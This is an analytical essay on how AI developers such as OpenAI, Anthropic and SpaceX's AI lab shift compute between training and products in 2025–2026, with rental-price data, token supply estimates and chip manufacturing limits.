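Much of Anthropic's reported research spending goes into products that it sells almost immediately. *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026) notes that the cost of developing models counts as research and development, and that models released within the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. An ordinary software company can sell a product for years after paying to develop it, but Anthropic has to keep training new models just to keep its current customers. Some of its research compute is therefore closer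 to a running cost of the product than to an investment in more capable models.

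## Reported cases of compute moved between training and products

Half-year accounts can't show whether researchers lost chips for three weeks. Evidence for transfers that short comes from a handful of episodes that executives have discussed or insiders have leaked. The table lists the four best documented. No one describing these episodes names a training run that started or finished late as a result.

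| Episode | Who gave up compute | Who got it | How long | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's image generator, March 2025 | OpenAI's researchers | people making images | unknown, apparently temporary | OpenAI's chief executive and president |
| Closure of the Sora video app, March 2026 | people making videos | OpenAI's next model and the products that run on it | permanently | a leaked memo and press reports |
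| Peak-hour limits on Claude, March 2026 | subscribers during busy hours | other customers, and perhaps research | about six weeks | Anthropic and its staff |
| Lease of Colossus 1, from May 2026 | SpaceX's AI lab | Anthropic | continuing, with 90 days' notice | both companies |

### The image generator

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, and huge numbers of people used it to request pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. At one point ChatGPT gained a million users in under an hour, according to *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect* (Okemwa, 2025). OpenAI delayed the rollout to free users and temporarily limited how much people could use it. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had also borrowed compute from research and slowed down some features.

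OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the transfer more fully in a video the company posted on X around the end of 2025. He said OpenAI had made "very painful decisions to take a bunch of compute from research" because it couldn't otherwise keep the image generator running, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*).

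Neither man said how many chips moved, when researchers got them back or what research they had been doing. As a rough estimate, OpenAI had about 560,000 H100-equivalents at the end of March 2025 if its fleet grew steadily that year. Moving 5% of them for a month would have taken about 20 million chip-hours from research, enough for many experiments and a seventh of what the imaginary 50,000-chip pretraining run in the first section used. But the fleet was growing by about 13% a month on average, so new chips could have replaced the ones that were moved in less than two weeks. Delays in installing GB200s that spring may have made the wait longer.

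Gizmodo read the video partly as an excuse. Google's Gemini 3 had just impressed the industry, and Altman had declared a "code red", when Brockman explained that OpenAI's products were too popular for its research to keep up. But Altman had described the same transfer in May, months before Gemini 3, so that can't be the full explanation. Gizmodo also suspected that the video was a pitch for data center money, which is harder to dismiss. OpenAI followed the video with a graphic about how compute leads to better products and more revenue, and Altman had also said that more compute would let the company offer more AI. Brockman and Altman both had a reason to describe the transfer, but their account is probably true, since it is specific and not very flattering.

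### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's leaders have said more about how unpleasant dividing compute is than about how they do it. Brockman told Kim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get, and that dividing it causes the company's most intense conversations. Goldman (2026) reports in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs* that he has also called the job "pain and suffering".

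Heath (2026) describes a reorganisation in March 2026 that left Mark Chen in charge of research, Brockman in charge of "scaling" and Fidji Simo in charge of nearly everything else, including products. Altman planned to spend more time on fundraising and data centers. Research and products therefore have different bosses, and when they can't agree on chips, the dispute presumably goes to Altman.

Brockman was clearer about how OpenAI chooses between products in an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He ranked a personal assistant and an AI that can carry out hard tasks highest, and said the company didn't have enough compute even for those two. A lower-ranked product is more likely to survive if it uses the same underlying technology as the main GPT models, because OpenAI then doesn't have to develop a separate model for it. He gave this as the reason for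 continuing to invest in image generation, which had taken researchers' chips a year earlier.

Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether companies still needed large training runs, given how much a model can improve after pretraining. Brockman replied that gains at each stage multiply, because a better pretrained model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes during reinforcement learning. That is a reason not to cut pretraining when products are short of chips, but it doesn't show how many chips OpenAI would refuse to give up for it.

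A compute shortage can also keep a company from releasing a model it has already trained. In August 2025, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but couldn't offer them because it lacked the capacity (Fortune (2025)). If so, OpenAI kept at least some chips in research that it could have used to serve a better model. The remark is weak evidence, though, because AI companies usually have unreleased models better than their public ones, and at the same event Altman told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centers.

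### Where Sora's chips went

In late March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator, Sora, including both the roughly six-month-old app and the service that let other developers use the model. In a brief public statement, the company mentioned growing demand for compute and said the Sora research team would keep working on simulating the world for robotics (AI World's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026)).

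Altman wrote in a memo to staff that closing Sora would free compute to run "Spud", the code name of OpenAI's next model, according to a report quoted by Parekh in *AI*. He also wrote that the company had finished pretraining Spud and expected to have a very strong model in a few weeks. OpenAI had reportedly begun using Sora's computing resources to run Spud before it announced the closure (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*). The Wall Street Journal described the purpose as powering coding and business products that would use Spud (Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*).

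So Sora's capacity went both to a new model and to other products, because the products were going to run on the new model. Some of it may have gone to Spud's reinforcement learning, but not to its pretraining, which was already over. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was probably Spud, in April, so Altman's estimate of a few weeks seems to have been about right.

Sora probably used a small share of OpenAI's compute. It was losing roughly $1 million a day, enough to rent about 21,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, or 1.2% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Sora's computing costs were higher than its losses if revenue covered some of them, and lower if much of the loss came from salaries and other expenses.

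Yet eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More* reports that employees complained Sora was using up GPUs while OpenAI faced intense competition from Anthropic and Google. They may have been thinking of research as well as the app, since the Sora team had proposed training a new model that would have competed with the GPT models for chips and engineers. This fits what Brockman told Kantrowitz, that Sora was a separate branch of technology and that keeping up two branches was very hard with limited compute. Closing the app may therefore have saved more compute for future training than it freed at the time, although OpenAI would have spent some of that compute on the robotics work anyway.

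OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora, and might have done so even with chips to spare. The app was losing money, and its daily users had peaked at around a million and then fallen by more than half. Heath writes that the company had also struggled to make content deals for it. Meanwhile, business use was growing quickly, and the number of tokens OpenAI processed for developers rose from 6 billion a minute in October to 15 billion in late March.

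### Anthropic's busy hours

Anthropic first tried to move customers out of its busiest hours by offering them more usage at other times. From March 13 to 28, 2026, it doubled subscribers' five-hour allowance outside the period from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays (Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026)). Before the offer ended, it made the allowance run out faster during those six hours. An Anthropic employee said on X that about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before, but only around 2% of those on its largest individual plan (PiunikaWeb (2026)).

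Weekly allowances stayed the same, so subscribers could still get as much work out of Claude if they did some of it later. Moving work out of the busiest hours can free chips for training without reducing total use. Suppose serving needs 1,000 chips at the busiest time and 600 on average. If customers move a tenth of their busy-hour requests to the evening, the company needs 900 chips for serving and can give the other 100 to a training run around the clock.

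Anthropic may have been moving its own training as well. An unnamed source told Axios that the company scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs. Most of Anthropic's chips cost the same whether or not they are busy, so the saving would presumably come from renting fewer extra chips for the peak. The restricted hours made up 30 of the 168 hours in a week, so a 100-day training run that paused for all of them would take about 122 days. It seems more likely that the company moved experiments and other work that is easy to interrupt, but one sentence from one source isn't enough to confirm this.

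Customers and researchers may therefore both have given way in the same hours. Still, most of Anthropic's compute stayed with research and internal use, and the company paid a price for leaving customers short. In the 90 days to April 8, its service for developers was available 98.95% of the time, which means about 23 hours of downtime. At 99.99%, a typical commitment for a software company, the total would have been 13 minutes. The software company Retool switched its AI agent to an OpenAI model because of the outages, and OpenAI said it would double its own limits after Anthropic tightened its peak-hour ones. (Not every outage comes from a lack of chips. Fast-growing services also break for ordinary engineering reasons.)

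Anthropic ended the peak-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for individual subscribers in early May, when it leased Colossus 1. The same day, it doubled the tool's five-hour allowances and raised its limits for developers. Anthropic had waited for another company's chips instead of taking enough from its own researchers to lift the limits.

### SpaceX rents out its chips

SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI early in 2026, and with it the Colossus data centers around Memphis. In May it leased all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, and either side could end the lease with 90 days' notice (quoted by Willison (2026)). Musk later said that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days, and had asked for the short term so that it could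 take the chips back if it needed them (The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026)).

Epoch AI estimates that xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025. It estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000, though adding up the reported mix of chips gives about 250,000. SpaceX therefore rented out between a third and a half of the computing power its AI lab had a few months earlier.

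The lease probably reduced training of Grok, the lab's own model, by much less than that. Musk wrote that the lab had already moved its training to Colossus 2 (quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*), and SpaceX told investors in May that it was training Grok 5 there. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Bloomberg reported a less flattering reason for the lease, which was that SpaceX had tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers and run into network delays and mismatched chips. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* adds that the other sites were more than ten miles away and that old network equipment made the delays worse.

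These explanations are compatible, since a company would naturally move training away from a site where it worked badly. SpaceX was about to sell shares and had reason to present the lease as a free choice, but it faces legal liability for what it writes in a prospectus. The site could still have run experiments or reinforcement learning on its own, so Grok's researchers presumably lost useful computing capacity. Grok wouldn't have needed the site much to serve customers, since downloads of its app fell from over 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, although a scandal over sexualised images had inflated the January figure.

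### How a lease can help the tenant's training

Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, said the company would use the Colossus chips for inference (Business Insider, *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*, 2026). The lease could still help Anthropic's training by letting it keep using other chips for research.

Suppose a tenant has 400 chips, with 150 serving customers and 250 in research, and needs another 100 to meet customer demand. Without a lease, the tenant moves 100 chips from research to serving customers, which leaves 150 for research. If it leases 100 chips to meet the demand instead, research stays at 250. The leased chips never train anything, but the tenant has 100 more chips for training than it would have had without them.

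The owner loses whatever the 100 chips were doing before. If it was using them for training as efficiently as the tenant does, the lease moves training from one company to the other and the total doesn't change. But if the owner was getting only 11% of their rated speed, the figure reported for Colossus 1, and the tenant gets a more typical 40%, the owner loses only as much training as the tenant gets from about 28 chips. The lease then increases total training.

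All of this assumes that the tenant would otherwise have taken chips from research to serve customers. If it would have turned those customers away instead, only they benefit from the lease. Anthropic had been limiting customers before the lease and relaxed the limits as soon as it signed, so subscribers probably gained first. Researchers may have gained later, as demand kept rising and, without the lease, would have put more pressure on Anthropic to take their chips.

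The rent can also pay for the owner's next data center. At the full price, Anthropic's payments came to $3.75 billion a quarter. SpaceX's AI division had an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion on revenue of about $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, so the rent could turn a loss like that into a profit. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what xAI had at the end of 2025. A lease on these terms might leave Grok with fewer chips in 2026 but more in 2027, if SpaceX keeps the new ones for itself.

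Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic already had the whole of Colossus 1, so the increase must have come from other sites or higher prices. Google also agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX, for $920 million a month from October 2026. Colossus 1 being a poor site for training can explain the first lease, but not these later agreements.

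The New York Times reported in November that Musk had in August renamed a group chat of AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He also asked them to justify their GPU use and cared more about revenue per GPU than benchmark scores (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026)). Renting compute to Anthropic and Google now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026). In September the company reportedly ended its AI companion project, and in November it laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video tool (The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*).

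If Musk applies that standard consistently, Grok researchers can keep a chip only if their use of it is worth more to SpaceX than what Anthropic will pay for it. This is the equal-value rule with one of the values set by a rival's offer, and it could easily displace a weaker developer's training. But SpaceX may be selling compute because Grok had already fallen behind, as the name of the chat suggests. In that case, the leases are more a result of weak research than a cause of it.

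### Google, Meta and Nvidia

Google divides its chips among its own models, its other products and outside customers, some of which compete with it. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 4 million were running. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. The other half goes to Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, and to uses such as recommending videos. The cloud half includes running Gemini for business customers, so the cloud and DeepMind shares overlap. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work gets slightly under half of the total, or a little under 2 million H100-equivalents. That would not be much more than OpenAI's 1.74 million, although Google as a company has far more compute.

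A small change in this division would greatly affect training. One percent of the 4 million chips is 40,000, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for the run that trained GPT-4.5. Anthropic trains and runs Claude partly on Google's chips, so some of the computing power that Google built is improving a competitor to Gemini. How much less compute DeepMind has as a result is unclear, because Google's other cloud customers would also have wanted those chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of the opposite problem, that cloud companies could favour their own AI products when they decide who gets compute (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

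Google now leases chips from SpaceX, an AI developer, while renting out its own chips to another. Contracts with cloud customers limit how quickly Google can take chips back, so renting more may be the only quick way to get them. The lease doesn't show whether Google was short of chips for research, for its own products or for its cloud business.

Meta has no comparable cloud business, so frontier training there competes mainly with the large AI models that choose ads and posts for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that these models and frontier models each used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, so an equal split would give each side about 1.15 million, or fewer if some chips were not yet installed.

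The frontier share has probably risen since then. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the company's new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute" while he was recruiting for it. Meta also signed large deals to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025. Better recommendations raise advertising revenue almost immediately, so taking chips from the recommendation systems would cost Meta revenue. Renting let it expand frontier research without taking those chips. If the growth turns out to have come mainly from rented chips, Meta's products will have given up very little compute for its research. It isn't clear from Zuckerberg's promise whether the lab's extra compute was rented or taken from products.

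Nvidia's researchers compete with its customers for the chips it makes. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the company's applied deep learning research, told Goldman in April 2026 that his team's main complaint was that it wanted more GPUs. He said that when he asks for them, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, will reply, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." At more than $30,000 a chip, giving Catanzaro's team 10,000 would mean at least $300 million in lost or delayed sales.

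Catanzaro's team develops Nemotron, a family of models that anyone can download. He said that the shortage had pushed the team to make the models more efficient, and that the team had received more support over the previous six months as colleagues came to see its work as important. He didn't mention a delayed model. Unlike Nvidia, many of the customers who get the chips are trying to match the most capable models. His team's shortage may therefore have left more compute for frontier training elsewhere.

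### Who talks about shortages, and when

General complaints about shortages are weaker evidence than accounts of particular transfers. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 and plans to spend much of it on infrastructure. Later that year, Brockman told an audience that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand, and suggested that the company with the most would win (Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*). He may believe this, but OpenAI's spending plans would give him a reason to say it even if he didn't.

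Rivals have their own reasons to talk about shortages. Many outsiders use an estimate of Anthropic's capacity from a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and OpenAI gained customers when Anthropic had outages. Companies are more careful in prospectuses, but much of a prospectus describes what could go wrong. Anthropic warns that if it fails to direct compute effectively, it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). This confirms that training and products compete for compute, but it doesn't show that either has suffered.

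The published cases also probably overstate how often products lose compute to research, relative to the reverse, because cuts to products are easier to see. Customers noticed within days when Anthropic tightened its limits, and they complained in public. Only a company's researchers know when it cancels experiments, and they have usually signed agreements not to discuss their work. Companies seldom announce when a training run is due to start, so a postponed one leaves little trace. Even a late release is hard to interpret, because companies also hold models back for safety or security reasons.

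These transfers also tend to become public months later. Altman mentioned the loan from research about two months after the image generator launched, and Brockman gave a fuller account about nine months after the launch. If a company took chips from its researchers in the autumn of 2026, the public might not hear about it until well into 2027.

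## Chip rental prices and the growth of demand for AI output

Companies rarely disclose when they move chips between research and products, but anyone can look up roughly what the same chips rent for. If a company could rent out a chip for $4 an hour, an hour of training on it costs at least $4, whatever the company originally agreed to pay for the chip. This is the opportunity cost from the economic models, measured by what other companies would pay. The cost is higher if the company's own customers would pay more than the rent, as Anthropic's pay-by-use customers probably would have in early 2026.

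No central exchange records what everyone pays to rent chips, and most compute is rented under long private contracts that outsiders see only in part. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of prices from large cloud companies, marketplaces and "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips), combined with surveys of contract prices. On-demand customers rent by the hour, while contract customers commit to months or years.

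### How far rents rose in 2026

In early 2026, the rent for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 or GB200, rose 48%, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour. The rent for older H100s rose by roughly 30%. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand chips of every type were sold out, and that customers who had some wouldn't give them up even after prices rose. Cloud companies also began asking for longer minimum contracts, so a developer that needed chips for one busy quarter might have to keep paying for them long afterwards.

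Other trackers give quite different figures. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) uses data from the price tracker Silicon Data, and the investor Tunguz follows an index from its rival Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the list prices of the neocloud Nebius. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) takes the median of cloud providers' posted prices.

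| Chip and type of price | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, Silicon Data | just under $2 (January 2026) | nearly $3 (August 2026) | UDN |
| B200, Silicon Data | just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50 to $5.80 (August 2026) | UDN |
| B200, Ornn | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) | Tunguz |
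| B200, Nebius list price | $7.15 (September 2026) | $8.50 (October 2026) | Asianet Newsable |
| Chips released since 2024, median posted price | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | Sarı |

Silicon Data's B200 price in January was about twice Ornn's in early March. The indexes also differ on the size of the rise. Silicon Data's B200 price rose roughly 10% to 20% between January and August. Ornn's had risen 120% by October, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Both indexes rose, but I would not conclude much more from them.

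Prices for older chips are better evidence of a shortage. Chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, yet Ornn's prices for H100s rose 35% between January and October, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Buyers presumably turned to old chips because they couldn't get enough new ones. But Sarı finds that over two years, the median price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, while the price of still older ones fell. These medians are rough because the providers and chip models on offer change from month to month.

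Tunguz notes that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in B200 prices. New use after each release may have caused these jumps, but the timing is weak evidence for this because companies release major models so often that almost any jump would fall close to one.

### The rental value of a training run

A company that trains on 100,000 Blackwell chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours. It could rent those out for $594 million at $2.75 an hour or $881 million at $4.08, so the price rise adds $287 million to what it gives up by training.

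If the company signed a three-year contract at $2.75, it still pays $594 million for those 90 days. It could collect $881 million by renting the chips to someone else, so it forgoes a profit of $287 million by using them for training. A rival that has to rent its chips at the new price gives up the same $881 million, but has to pay all of it in cash. Long contracts therefore protect a training budget from rising rents, though higher rents also make selling the capacity more tempting. UDN notes that customers who signed at fixed prices in the previous two years were paying less than the market rate, and that cloud companies could charge them more once those contracts ended.

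Falling rents, by contrast, make training more attractive on chips that a company has to pay for anyway. If the market price drops back to $2.75, a company that signed at $4.08 still owes $881 million, but by training it gives up only $594 million in rental income.

The $881 million is an upper estimate of what the company could collect, since offering 100,000 chips at once would push the price down and its contract might not allow subletting. Still, SpaceX has made leases of this size to Anthropic. On a smaller scale, one broker expected AI companies to start renting out their clusters between training runs, according to World Journal (2026).

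### Signs of easing in November

Rents were still rising on October 1, when Nebius raised its list prices by 17% to 21%, but they began to fall in November. Contract prices for two newer Blackwell chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% that month, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. For many contracts, this was the first monthly fall SemiAnalysis had seen.

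The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". According to a summary of that report by NOWnews (2026), Ornn's on-demand B200 price fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24. The chief executive of Featherless AI had just agreed to leases of three to five years on two Blackwell chips for up to 20% less than October's average. An unnamed executive at another company said some multi-year rents had fallen 30% to 40%, the largest of the reported declines but the least certain. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

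SpaceX also cut its prices. It had been asking smaller customers for about $15 an hour for Blackwell chips and now asked for $10 to $12, according to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Anthropic was reportedly not renewing a lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants for around $5 an hour, compared with Ornn's price of $6.53. SpaceX wanted to fill its short leases before more new chips arrived in 2027. Even at $10 an hour, though, the 90-day run in the example would have a rental value of $2.16 billion. (An asking price for a small cluster is a poor guide to what a tenant would pay for 100,000 chips.)

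Other evidence suggests a smaller change. According to World Journal, TechCrunch reported on December 3 that SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all considered rental prices fairly stable, although the three firms' data come mostly from neoclouds. If Ornn's B200 price didn't change between its October reading and November 8, the 8.8% fall left it at about twice its January level.

Elon Musk said rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, where network speed matters little, but rising significantly for large blocks with fast networks. He rents out large blocks, so he had a reason to say this. His claim fits with The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, where brokers describe AI startups quietly trying to get rid of chips they had rented. A startup's spare cluster can serve customers or run experiments but is little use for a frontier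 pretraining run. My best guess is that by early December the shortage had eased for small buyers but had hardly eased for a developer that needed tens of thousands of linked chips.

### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI tried to measure supply and demand directly, in tokens. It calculated how much all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce if they served only Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens a second. After adjusting for the speeds that chips reach in real tests, it estimated a capacity of 20 billion output tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000, and 500 million with prompts of 128,000, a length that a long session with a coding agent can easily exceed. Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

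Epoch AI's estimate of demand starts from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees processed 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day if there were 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. The world has around 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If all these daily users matched Meta's staff, they would need about 160 million output tokens a second, or 4 billion if they matched Apple's limit. Epoch AI gives the range as 200 million to 4 billion. It bases growth on Google's token volume and an estimate for all providers, both of which had been rising about tenfold a year.

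If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity rises 2.9-fold a year. If demand starts at 4 billion tokens and capacity at 6 billion, demand would catch up in four or five months. If they start at 200 million and 20 billion, it would take more than four years. Under the assumptions of the longest prompts and the highest demand, demand was already eight times capacity. Epoch AI's conclusion that a "compute crunch" was near is therefore reasonable for coding agents, but the ranges are too wide to estimate when it would start.

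Token counts are also a flawed measure of demand. Google served all the tokens it counted on existing chips. If the number served grew tenfold while capacity for any given model grew 3.4-fold, companies must have used smaller models, better software or previously idle chips. The tenfold figure therefore doesn't measure growth in demand for the same model at the same price, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

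A token from a small model that summarises search results takes far less compute than a token from a frontier model. Suppose customers use 90 small-model tokens that need one unit of compute each and 10 large-model tokens that need 30 each, for a total of 390 units. If use of both models grows tenfold, so does the compute needed. If large-model use stays at 10 tokens and small-model use grows until the total reaches 1,000, the compute needed rises only 3.3-fold, to 1,290 units, which is about as fast as Epoch AI expected capacity to grow.

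The count for all providers was about 5 billion tokens a second. If this includes input, as Google's own count very likely does, then even with prompts of 128,000 tokens only about 39 million tokens a second were output, or 8% of the capacity for prompts of that length. At that level there should have been no shortage in 2026, so many of the tokens must have come from models larger than Kimi K2.6, or many of the chips must have been doing something else, such as training. Epoch AI's calculation leaves no chips for research, which took half or more of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic.

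By November, the supply of tokens for long tasks looked better. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that agent capacity grows 4.6-fold a year. If demand for agents still grew tenfold a year, it would outgrow capacity by a factor of 2.2 a year, instead of 2.9.

Customers' spending had also slowed by then. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023. In late November, the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026) relayed an Axios report that token prices had fallen sharply since the summer and that businesses' spending on AI had slowed abruptly, most of all among the heaviest users, even though usage had soared.

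Rents for H100s rose over the same year, while the price of using AI fell. These two changes alone don't support Axios's conclusion that the economics of AI were getting worse, because better software can increase the number of tokens a chip produces. A chip that produces a million tokens an hour at $5 per million brings in $5 an hour. If better software triples its output and the price halves, it brings in $7.50 an hour, and a company could pay a higher rent for it. The slowdown in spending is more of a warning for anyone renting out chips, because it suggests that customers don't always buy enough extra tokens to make up for lower prices.

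### The limits on making more chips

High rental prices should encourage chip companies to make more chips, but these companies depend on a few suppliers for parts. In an AI chip, advanced packaging joins processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which holds the data the processors need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors, using the most advanced methods, and most of the memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

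Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. They could therefore double their use of processors by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. For memory and packaging, they had almost no other buyers left to outbid, so their use could grow only as new factories opened. TSMC expanded packaging quickly, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later.

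The tightest limit seems to have changed since then. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025, and by spring 2026 SemiAnalysis considered advanced processors scarce too. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build and that demand had exceeded many chipmakers' forecasts.

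Training and serving share these limits even when they use different chips. Google's separate training and serving chips, for example, both need high-bandwidth memory and packaging. A company that orders only serving chips may therefore take parts that could have gone into its own or another company's training chips.

Total AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that the amount added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

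### Who has the rest of the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the available compute, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage. The estimate starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, or 20% to 30% of the running total. The AI labs at Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%. Chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers might add as much as 5%. These shares sum to between 35% and 50%, so the five developers probably used less than half, but not by a wide margin if installation is slow.

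The rest of the compute went to smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. The leading developers were short of chips because they wanted more than they had ordered, and other users had already contracted for the remainder.

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows without taking chips away from anyone. Suppose they have 20 of the world's 100 units of compute, and in a year the total triples to 300 while theirs quadruples to 80. The two companies take 60 of the 200 new units, which slows everyone else's growth, but everyone else still goes from 80 units to 220, nearly three times as many. This can't continue for many years, because the two companies' share keeps rising.

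Commercial AI products can therefore crowd out training at other organizations as well as at the companies that sell them. When customers of Claude or ChatGPT pay for more chips, chip rents rise for smaller developers and universities that want to train models. CNAS warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists.

### Different uses behind the same price

The rental price alone doesn't show how developers typically divide chips between training and customers. Suppose three developers all face a rent of $4.08. One moves chips from training to customers because customers pay more. Another keeps its training run going because it expects the finished model to be worth more than the rent. A third has just raised money and is bidding for chips to train a larger model, which helps push the price up. SemiAnalysis lists such fundraising, by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer labs,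 among the causes of the shortage. Anthropic's research compute grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026, while rents were rising.

A falling price is just as ambiguous. November's drop could have come from weaker customer spending, new chips, or startups giving up on training their own models. In early December, SpaceX, which was renting out much of its own capacity, asked cloud companies for GB300s that were already running. IBTimes UK quotes Musk as saying he wanted the chips to serve Grok's users, so that he could use the part of Colossus 2 he hadn't rented out entirely for training.

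## Whether product revenue pays for more training compute than products use

A company can pay for training chips with money from customers or from investors, who invest partly because they expect revenue from customers to repay them later. If that money buys chips that a company without products could not have ordered, the products may add more compute to research than they take away.

### What customers leave for research

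Customers add to the research budget only if they pay more than it costs to serve them. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates the difference for OpenAI from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model. The estimate covers everything OpenAI sold in those four months because outsiders can't separate one model's sales from another's.

OpenAI's revenue during GPT-5's four months was about $6.1 billion, just under half of its revenue for 2025. The company reportedly kept 33% of the year's $13.1 billion in revenue after paying to run its models, so running them cost about $8.8 billion. Sevilla and colleagues assign the same fraction of that cost, $4.1 billion, to the four months and add $0.2 billion for other equipment, which leaves $1.8 billion. Product staff cost about $1.2 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and offices, lawyers and administration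 $0.2 billion, which results in a small loss. OpenAI also reportedly owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue for the period, or $1.2 billion.

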